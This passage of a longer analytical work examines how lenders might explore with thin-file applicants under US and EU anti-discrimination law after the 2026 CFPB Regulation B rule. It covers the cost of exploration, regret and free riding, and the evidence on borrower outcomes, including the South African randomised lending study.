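On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule's effective date is 21 July, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without substantive changes.

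The CFPB bases its case on ECOA's wording. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this phrase refers to the consequences of an action and so supports disparate-impact claims. ECOA has no such phrase. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, which the CFPB takes to refer to the lender's reasons.

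Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that the new position contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. That authority is weaker than this suggests, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. One federal appeals court has accepted such claims, another did so in a decision that the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds, and two more assumed the claims were allowed without deciding the question.

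Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court that disagrees with the CFPB could later judge a lending decision made today. ECOA does protect lenders who complied in good faith with an official regulation, even if the regulation is later found invalid.

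Under the rule, a lender that explores without using race or sex no longer risks an ECOA claim based only on unintended effects. The CFPB expects lenders to experiment more with automated underwriting as a result. But the rule also removes a legal reason to explore, because it protects lenders that don't. A bank that refuses most applicants with sparse records no longer has to worry, under ECOA, that someone will show that a less disparate lending policy would have worked as well.

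The lender's motive remains a legal risk. The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. Because this includes advantaging, a bank's records could be used as evidence against it if they show that it set its bonus above the most profitable level to raise approvals of Black applicants.

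A claimant would still have to show that a short credit history is a proxy for race. That would be difficult, since many people with short histories are young, white or both. The CFPB left it to the courts to decide what evidence is enough.

### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA has an exception that might once have allowed a group-aware bonus. A for-profit lender may run a "special purpose credit program" to meet special social needs, under CFPB standards. Under the old standards, the lender needed a written plan and had to serve people who probably wouldn't otherwise get credit, or would get it on worse terms. It could limit the program to people of a particular race, national origin or sex.

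Group-aware exploration might have fitted those standards quite well. The plan had to include a date for ending the program or for reviewing whether it was still needed, and an uncertainty bonus is supposed to be temporary. This is an inference from the old standards, and no regulator approved it.

For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Some commenters objected that a lender would in effect have to declare that it would otherwise break the law. An exploring lender couldn't honestly provide this evidence, because it would have refused the applicant over a low or uncertain estimate, not over her religion or age.

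The CFPB justified the ban by saying it had found no evidence of any credit market where, without these programs, people couldn't get credit because of their race or sex. When opponents sent it studies of continuing discrimination, the CFPB replied that unlawful discrimination by some lenders doesn't mean people can't get credit at all. This test is very demanding, since a borrower who can get only an expensive loan still has access to credit. In June 2026 the CFPB also withdrew its earlier guidance on designing these programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

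The commentary still includes an example that suits group-blind exploration, in which a lender designs a product for people who fall short of its usual standards because they have little credit experience or borrowed from lenders that don't report to credit bureaus. The lender may not need a special purpose program for this, because the CFPB confirmed that a program needs no exemption if it is open to people regardless of protected characteristics and its criteria aren't proxies or pretexts.

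ECOA's ban on using race and sex doesn't apply to programs expressly authorised by law for disadvantaged people, or to programs that nonprofits run for their members or for economically disadvantaged people. A nonprofit lender might therefore have more freedom to try a group-aware bonus, but it would still have to comply with other laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives people of all races the same right to make contracts.

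### Where disparate impact still applies

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court has held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a mortgage lender can still face the argument that exploration would have met its business needs with a smaller gap between groups. A car lender faces that argument only where state law allows it.

Several states intend to keep enforcing their own laws, while federal agencies are reducing enforcement. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like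 CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Group-blind exploration might help lenders avoid such choices, since it could narrow the gap without using anyone's race. But a lender that compared five neutral approval rules and picked the one that approved the most Black applicants would have made a race-conscious choice of rule. Whether that is unlawful depends on the same unresolved question about motive.

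The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on 29 October 2026 over all the main changes in the CFPB's rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB wrote the parts of the rule to stand separately. If a court struck down only the part on special purpose programs, lenders could again limit those programs by race or sex, but Regulation B would still not allow disparate-impact claims.

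### What to tell a refused applicant

ECOA also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the main reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, saying that the applicant missed a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards isn't enough. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any of the main reasons. The 2026 rule didn't change these duties.

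Regulation B has no special provision for lotteries. Suppose two applicants with one-year credit files both have an estimated repayment probability of 78%, against a threshold of 80%, and the lender draws one of them for an exploratory loan. It could tell the other that his credit history is too short. That would be true, but the person who got the loan had the same history. A more honest notice would say:

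> Your credit history is too short for our ordinary approval standard. We approve a random selection of applicants in this position, and you were not among them.

The first sentence tells him what he could improve, and the second explains why someone just like him got a loan. The law is unsettled on whether the lender must include the second sentence. Leaving it out is misleading and legally risky, because the draw decided which of the two applicants got the loan. The lender could still argue that the short history caused the refusal and the draw only offered a chance of an exception.

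The upper-bound rule can refuse a salaried applicant and approve a cash-paid one with the same estimate. To explain the refusal, the lender can list whatever kept the salaried applicant's estimate below 80%. A complete explanation would add that the lender already knows enough about people like him, which is accurate but doesn't help him improve his application.

### The European Union

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Directives from 2000 and 2004 ban both in access to goods and services, including loans, the first on grounds of racial or ethnic origin and the second on grounds of sex. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination is using an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is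 an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

A bonus based on ethnicity or sex would be direct discrimination. The directives let member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage, but a bank can't assume that its scheme qualifies. Accurate statistics are also unlikely to be a good defence. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that allowed insurers to charge men and women different prices on the basis of actuarial data. That case concerned insurance, so applying it to credit is an inference.

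A bonus or random draw that ignores group membership is easier to defend, because learning who repays is a plausible legitimate aim. If the rule put an ethnic group at a disadvantage, the lender would still have to show that it was necessary. The same applies to an ordinary cut-off, so European lenders have a legal reason to consider alternatives. Most American car lenders no longer have that reason under federal law.

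The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, limits how far a lender can explore. A lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. An applicant with a 78% chance of repaying would probably pass that test, and one with a 20% chance would not. If the assessment is automated, the consumer can also ask for an explanation and a human review. It would be hard to explain the decision truthfully without mentioning the random draw.

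The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It permits them but requires risk management, checks for bias in the data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The postponement takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

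One of the Act's technical requirements addresses a problem close to selective labels. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, its developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will distort the data it learns from later. A credit model that rejects applicants from a group and then learns only from approved loans has this kind of feedback loop. The Act doesn't require exploration, but a lender could reasonably present it as one way to meet this duty.

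## What does exploration cost, and who pays?

A lender that ignores race and sex is probably free to explore, but it still has to decide whether it can afford to. It loses money when the extra borrowers default, and it recovers that money only if what it learns changes its later decisions. Borrowers also gain and lose from exploration, in ways that don't appear in the lender's accounts.

### The lender's sum

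The cash-paid applicants repaid 78 of their first 100 loans. The lender gains 25 cents per dollar on a repaid loan and loses the whole dollar on a default, so it expects to lose 2.5 cents per dollar on the next loan to this group. Another 100 loans of $1,000 each would lose $2,500 on average.

The money buys a better estimate. Under a normal approximation, the value of that estimate works out like this:

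1. The lender's uncertainty about the true repayment rate has a standard deviation of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or 4.1 percentage points.
2. Another 100 loans would double the data. The new estimate could go up or down, and the standard deviation of the change is 4.1 / √2, or 2.9 points.
3. The new estimate has about a 25% chance of ending above the 80% threshold. For that, at least 83 of the 100 new borrowers must repay.
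4. When it does end above 80%, it averages 81.7%, and each later loan earns about 2.2 cents per dollar. Otherwise the lender goes back to refusing and earns nothing.
5. Averaged over both cases, the lender gains about 0.54 cents per dollar for each later applicant. Dividing 2.5 by 0.0054 gives roughly 460 later applicants before the trial has paid for itself.

The general formula is

gain per later applicant = (*g* + *l*) × *s* × [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))],

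where *s* is the standard deviation from step 2 and *z* is the distance from the estimate to the threshold, divided by *s*. φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area to its left.

If the 100 loans revealed the true rate exactly, the lender would gain 1.05 cents per later applicant and break even after about 240. A smaller trial also helps, because 50 loans cost half as much and provide more than half as much information. With 50 loans, the lender breaks even after about 370 later applicants.

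Whether 460 applicants is a lot depends on the lender. The trial earns 2.9 principals overall if 1,000 more people apply, but loses 1.4 if only 200 do. A lender with 100 such applicants a year needs 4.6 years to recover its money, or about six and a half if it discounts future profits by 10% a year. At 20%, a plausible rate for a young company funded by investors, it needs more than 14 years.

The result is even more sensitive to the estimate and to the size of the loss.

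| Change to the example | Expected loss on 100 loans, in principals | Later applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 460 |
| Estimate of 79% | 1.25 | 140 |
| Estimate of 77% | 3.75 | 1,230 |
| Estimate of 75% | 6.25 | 7,600 |
| Only 50 past loans | 2.5 | 190 |
| Lender recovers 10% of each defaulted loan | 0.3 | 25 |
| Collection adds 10% to the cost of each default | 4.7 | 2,100 |

Exploration costs almost nothing for a segment just below the threshold, but it has no realistic chance of paying for itself in a segment five points below. The salaried applicants already have 2,500 past loans, so another 100 would almost never change the decision, and the lender would not get its money back. The lender would also need to know its recovery rate precisely, because changing that rate by 10% either way moves the estimate from 25 applicants to 2,100.

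The calculation leaves out one factor that favors the trial and one that counts against it. A lender can stop early if the first results are bad, which makes the trial cheaper. The calculation also assumes that the lender knows nothing beyond the 100 loans. If most similar segments in the past turned out to be bad risks, the chance that this one does better than expected is below 25%.

### Regret

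Regret is the sum of such losses over time. The loss on each applicant is the expected profit from the best decision a lender could make if it knew the true repayment rates, minus the expected profit from the decision the lender actually made.

Suppose cash-paid applicants really repay 85% of the time. A lender that always refuses them gives up 6.25 cents per dollar, so its regret is 62.5 principals after 1,000 applicants and 625 after 10,000. Now suppose they repay only 70% of the time and the lender follows the upper-bound rule. It makes about 100 loans to them, loses 12.5 principals, and then stops, so its regret is still 12.5 after 10,000 applicants. A lender that refused them all would have no regret in this case, but it cannot know which case it is in.

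The upper-bound rule's regret grows slowly because its mistakes get smaller. The lender approves a bad segment only while the confidence interval reaches the threshold, so the interval's width roughly limits how much a mistaken loan can cost. That width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* loans. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 and so on is about 19 after 100 terms and 199 after 10,000, so total regret grows only about tenfold when the number of loans grows a hundredfold.

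This mainly reassures large lenders, because a guarantee about how regret grows gives little assurance about the first few hundred loans, when a small lender might run out of money. Regret also counts only the lender's losses, so a rule could have very low regret even if all the exploratory loans that default are in one neighbourhood.

### Why a single lender may not bother

A lender could calculate that exploration is worthwhile and still refuse to do it, because the losses come this year and the gains may not come until a different manager is in charge.

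Limited capital can rule out exploration. If a lender has a fixed amount of money and can lend it all to applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying, its real threshold is 90%. The interval for the cash-paid segment's repayment rate ends at 86%, so nothing the lender is likely to learn about that segment would change its decisions. Even a lender with money to spare must be able to absorb a larger loss than expected. If the segment's true repayment rate is 70%, the trial loses five times the expected amount.

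A lender that explores can also lose some of the benefit to its rivals. In Komiyama and Noda's model of hiring, each firm hires one worker and never hires again, and every later firm sees how that worker turned out. An experiment would help only other firms, so each firm picks whoever looks best on the shared record. Lenders keep making loans, so they can use what they learn, but credit bureaus show them some of the results of each other's loans. If the exploring lender keeps a quarter of later cash-paid applicants and its rivals get the rest, 1,840 people have to apply across the market before it recovers its money. The lenders as a group would break even after 460. Rivals who see that the borrowers repay may also offer them lower rates, and the explorer then has to cut its own, which further delays its recovery.

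*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) proves how large this advantage can be. In a standard bandit problem, the total regret of someone learning alone keeps growing slowly, but a free rider who watches that person can keep total regret below a fixed limit forever. In some cases the free rider doesn't need to see the results, only how often the other player chooses each option. A bank, for example, could learn quite a lot by noticing which customers a competitor keeps advertising to.

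Real credit reports reveal less than this. They show that someone repaid a loan, but usually not that her wages were paid in cash when she applied, so rivals learn about her more easily than about cash-paid applicants as a group. A lender can also protect its investment by not reporting loans to the bureaus, as payday lenders generally do, but this hurts its borrowers. Less sharing would not solve the wider problem either. Komiyama and Noda note that if firms shared information about only some workers, everyone would learn more slowly and underestimation would get worse.

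### Paying firms to explore

Exploration benefits others besides the firm that pays for it, so an economist would naturally propose a subsidy. Komiyama and Noda, whose temporary subsidy was discussed earlier as a form of affirmative action, also model when a market needs one.

If each round brings one candidate from each of the two equally skilled groups, firms that underestimate minority candidates early on eventually correct the mistake by themselves. Sometimes the majority candidate is weak enough that a firm hires the minority candidate despite underestimating him, and everyone learns from the result.

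This stops working when the majority sends many candidates. Komiyama and Noda prove this for one minority candidate facing more than log₂ *N* majority candidates, where *N* is the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates are enough. At least one of the ten is nearly always good enough to beat an underestimated rival, so firms may never hire the minority candidate and discover their mistake.

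The subsidy pays a firm the difference between the optimistic and central estimates for the worker it hires. In the cash-paid segment, this would be 8.1 percentage points times 1.25, or about 10 cents per dollar lent. A lender with enough capital would need only 2.5 cents per dollar to break even, because it can approve a loan without turning down another applicant, whereas a firm choosing among candidates gives up the next-best one.

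The hybrid version pays the full subsidy only while

optimistic estimate − central estimate > *a* × (the typical spread in candidates' predicted skill),

and nothing after that. Once uncertainty is small compared with the ordinary differences between candidates, strong minority candidates get hired without help and the data keeps coming. The government has to choose *a*. A higher value ends the subsidy sooner but weakens the guarantee on regret, and as *a* approaches zero the guaranteed limit on spending disappears. With *a* set to 1, in simulations of 1,000 hires with ten majority and two minority candidates per round, the hybrid needed far less money than the ordinary subsidy. It also had lower regret, probably because it didn't go on hiring minority workers after it had learned enough.

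Komiyama and Noda are less sure about the Rooney Rule, which costs the government nothing. The US National Football League introduced it to make teams interview ethnic-minority candidates for senior coaching jobs. In the model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something extra about both. Both may come from the majority every time unless the rule guarantees a minority candidate an interview. That guarantee ends the underestimation if interviews are informative enough.

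But the rule keeps denying interviews to skilled majority candidates even after firms have learned what they need to know. When the majority is much larger, its second-best candidate is often better than the minority's best, so the firms lose a little in every round and regret grows in proportion to the number of hires. In the simulation, the rule produced more regret than doing nothing. Dropping it after 100 rounds reduced regret and still led to fairer hiring.

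All of this assumes that the groups repay equally often, in which case underestimating one of them is both unfair and wasteful. If one group repays less often, fairness and efficiency can conflict, and low regret no longer implies fair decisions. Komiyama and Noda acknowledge the same problem for differences in skill.

### What happened to borrowers in South Africa

The lender counts a refused loan as zero when it calculates profit and loss, but the refusal may harm or help the applicant. She may lose her job because she can't repair her car, or she may avoid a debt she couldn't repay.

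Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied what happened to people on both sides of such a decision. They worked with the South African lender mentioned earlier, which made small, expensive loans to the working poor. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too cautious. More than 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches in late 2004. Loan officers sorted the people they would have refused into 705 clear refusals and 787 near misses. A computer then picked 325 of the near misses at random for the officers to approve.

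The officers complied only 53% of the time, although their managers had instructed them to. Their pay still depended partly on how well their loans performed during the experiment, which gave them a reason to put short-term loan performance ahead of exploration.

The typical loan was about $127, or 40% of the borrower's gross monthly income. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470 in four monthly instalments, an annual rate of 200%. An independent firm that didn't know about the experiment surveyed 626 of the 787 applicants six to twelve months later. The table compares all the applicants the computer picked with all those it didn't, whether or not they got a loan.

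| Outcome | Average | Effect of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant has a job | 80% | +11 points |
| Nobody in the household went hungry in the past month | 86% | +6 points |
| Household income is above the poverty line | 61% | +7 points |
| Applicant has a credit score after about one year | 88% | +8 points |
| Applicant has a credit score after about two years | 90% | +7 points |

The poverty result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, while the others meet it. Among applicants who had a credit score, those the computer picked scored no worse than the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that they gradually fell into debt. The exception is mental health, where a combined measure of stress and depression got worse, though this result was also borderline. J-PAL, a research network that summarises randomised trials, reports that symptoms of depression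 fell among men even as perceived stress rose.

Eleven percentage points is a surprisingly large effect on employment for a $127 loan, especially when only half of the people picked received one. Karlan and Zinman think the money helped people get to work after a setback, such as a broken-down car. But everyone had a job when they applied, and when people were asked directly about leaving a job, the difference was only about three points, so the true effect may well be smaller than the table suggests.

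The lender also profited. It made 172 of these marginal loans, and 71.5% of the borrowers repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary new borrowers. After accounting for staff time, it earned about 201 rand ($32) per marginal loan and 284 rand per ordinary one. The profit on the marginal loans is statistically well established. Both J-PAL and the paper describe these loans as substantially less profitable than ordinary ones, but that difference is not well established. Near misses with low credit scores earned the lender about as much as those with high scores, so the scores were of little use for ranking doubtful applicants.

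Borrowers paid for this experiment through the interest rate. At the 25% return in the cash-paid example, a lender with a 71.5% repayment rate would lose nearly 11 cents per dollar lent if defaulters repaid nothing. At 200% a year, a lender can approve applicants much further down its list and still make money. Evidence that exploration is profitable at such rates doesn't apply to a bank charging a tenth as much.

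The officers also chose which of the selected applicants to approve, presumably the ones they liked best. The results therefore show what happens when a lender reconsiders applicants it narrowly rejected, and approving them purely at random might turn out worse for both the lender and the borrowers. Nobody knows whether the lender would have relaxed its standards permanently, because a bank holding company absorbed it before it could apply the results.

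### When a loan makes someone worse off

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what extra lending does to a group's credit scores. A borrower's expected change in score is

(chance of repaying × points gained) − (chance of defaulting × points lost).

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes off 150. Borrowing then raises her score on average only if her chance of repaying is above 150/225, or about 67%. At 78% she gains 25.5 points on average, and at 60% she loses 15.

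With these numbers, loans with a repayment probability between 67% and the lender's 80% threshold cost the lender money but help borrowers on average. Exploration just below the threshold stays in this range, but a rule that adds a large bonus to very uncertain estimates can easily approve loans below 67%. For example, an applicant with an estimate of 62%, give or take 20 percentage points, passes the upper-bound test but can expect to lose about 10 points from the loan. The lower limit that Yang and colleagues put on exploration therefore protects borrowers as well as the lender, if the lender sets it high enough.

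Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that gets loans. The curve rises while the lender is approving the strongest applicants, peaks, and then falls until the group is worse off than if nobody had borrowed. A lender that only maximises profit doesn't lend enough to cause this harm, as long as it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. But having to approve both groups at equal rates may lead it to lend that much. If the disadvantaged group is small, the most profitable way to comply is to lend to many more of its members and barely change lending to the majority, so a rule meant to protect the group can lower its scores.

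One of their results favours exploration, though. If the lender underestimates a group's chance of repaying, it starts out lending them too little, which leaves more room for extra loans to help. Otherwise, they assume that the lender knows everyone's chance of repaying, follow borrowers for only one round, and treat refusal as harmless.

Later work is more encouraging for lenders. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses similar dynamics but lets the same people apply again. Lending to an applicant with a 78% chance of repaying loses 2.5 cents per dollar on average. If repaying raises her chance to 83%, her next loan earns an average of 3.75 cents per dollar. She has a 78% chance of reaching that second loan, so it is worth about 2.9 cents per dollar when the lender makes the first. Over the two loans, the lender comes out slightly ahead, even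 without learning anything about similar applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when repayment improves borrowers' prospects, a lender that approves people just below its break-even point has lower losses in the next round. They also simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit scores, with a default costing five times what a repaid loan earned. The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was a score of about 655. Cut-offs as low as about 580 could reduce refusals and leave the lender better off in the next round, with the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. This lower limit was 620 when repayment added half as many points to a borrower's score, and 550 when it added twice as many.

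The lender did not benefit when the aim was to equalise approval rates, because it then also refused white applicants who would have been profitable. All of these comparisons count only the next round and leave out what the lender lost on the first loans. The cut-offs also depend on race, which American lenders can't use in this way.

An exploring lender's decisions may become more accurate only because its loans have damaged customers' credit. In one test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending more to Black applicants then made them less creditworthy, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate because more of its refusals were now correct. The lender's profit did not improve in this way.

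### Who carries the burden

A lender can spread its own losses across many borrowers. If it recovers the principal of 2.5 loans from 10,000 ordinary borrowers, each pays an extra 2.5 cents per $100 borrowed. The harm to borrowers who default is harder to spread. If the cash-paid segment's true repayment rate is 70%, about 30 of the 100 exploratory borrowers default and may lose 150 credit score points each. The average score still rises slightly because the other 70 gain points, but this does little for those who default.

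*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future customers impose on the present one. Within a group, early borrowers take the risk, and later applicants benefit if the results are good. If the results are bad, the lender goes back to refusing everyone in the group, and the early defaulters have mainly helped the lender.

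The burden can also shift from one group to another. Raghavan and colleagues show that a minority can get worse results when an algorithm also serves a majority than when it serves the minority alone, and that in a certain sense no algorithm can avoid this. The seasonal workers in an earlier example were in that position, because the lender's model pooled them with 5,000 worse risks. Lending to one group can also help another, as when a lender learns from loans to cash-paid workers in one community how to serve cash-paid workers everywhere.

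A lender could reduce the harm to borrowers who default by forgiving part of an exploratory loan or by keeping the default off their credit records. Either would weaken the reason to repay, and the lender would learn how people behave under terms it doesn't normally offer. It could at least tell applicants that the loan is exploratory and what the risks are. The South African applicants never knew that a computer had randomised part of the decision. An applicant who learns that she falls short of the usual standard and that about one in five borrowers like her default might sensibly ask for a smaller loan.

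### Smaller loans and better information

A lender can cut the cost by making smaller exploratory loans. If the 100 exploratory loans are a tenth of the normal size, the expected loss falls from 2.5 normal principals to 0.25, and the lender recovers that loss after about 46 later applicants.

Overheads offset some of this benefit. Karlan and Zinman estimated that processing, monitoring and collection took about 64 rand of staff time per marginal loan, or 6% of an average loan of roughly 1,000 rand. The same work would cost more than 60% of a 100-rand loan. Software can make small loans cheaper to process, but chasing a defaulter takes about as long however much she owes.

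Small loans may also give misleading results. The South African lender offered larger loans and better prices to customers who repaid, so first-time borrowers had a reason to repay that had little to do with whether they could afford a larger loan. A lender that raises the amount in steps can check at each step whether borrowers still repay. Karlan and Zinman report that the South African lender's later loans were typically much more profitable than its first ones, and the marginal customers seemed to follow the same pattern.

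The other way to save money is to find out more before lending. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) studies a lender that can pay to investigate some applicants, for example by checking whether they pay their phone bills on time. In one example, the lender has 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. A loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have good credit histories, and lending to each is worth $750. The other eight have no history. Lending to four of them is worth $1,000 each and lending to the other four is worth nothing, but the lender can't tell which are which without a check.

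Without checks, the lender makes five loans to the people with histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it spends $400 to check all eight people without histories, it has enough left to lend to the four good borrowers it expects to find, for a total value of $4,000. The five people with excellent records then get no loans, and they might reasonably resent that.

Cai and colleagues' general method is to check people near the margin, because the result could change the decision about them. They tested it on the German Credit records, treating people who didn't own their homes as the group to help. Each check cost $100, and without one the lender knew only that 60% of this group were creditworthy. When at least $50,000 of the benefit had to go to this group, checks raised the total benefit by 17%, from $102,000 to $119,000.

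These are benefits to society, not profits. The test values a repaid loan at $1,000 and a default at minus $200, so even a borrower with a 20% chance of repaying is worth a loan if the budget allows. A commercial lender faces nearly the reverse, losing much more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, which could make checks more valuable. Suppose half of the applicants paid in cash have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 61% chance, as in the earlier example of thin credit files. Lending to all of them without checking loses an average of $25 per $1,000 loan, and the lender can't tell the two groups apart when they first apply. A perfect check would let the lender approve only the reliable half and earn about $94 for every applicant it checked, before paying for the check. At Cai and colleagues' price of $100, the check isn't quite worth it for a $1,000 loan, but it is for a $2,000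 one.

Checks also burden applicants with paperwork and a loss of privacy, as does Reich's affirmative information. They also can't fully replace exploration. Cai and colleagues assume that the lender already knows what a check is likely to reveal, and they suggest that it could find out by checking a small random sample. The sample would show, for example, how many applicants pay their phone bills on time, but a lender with no records of such people would still have to lend to some of them to learn how often they repay.
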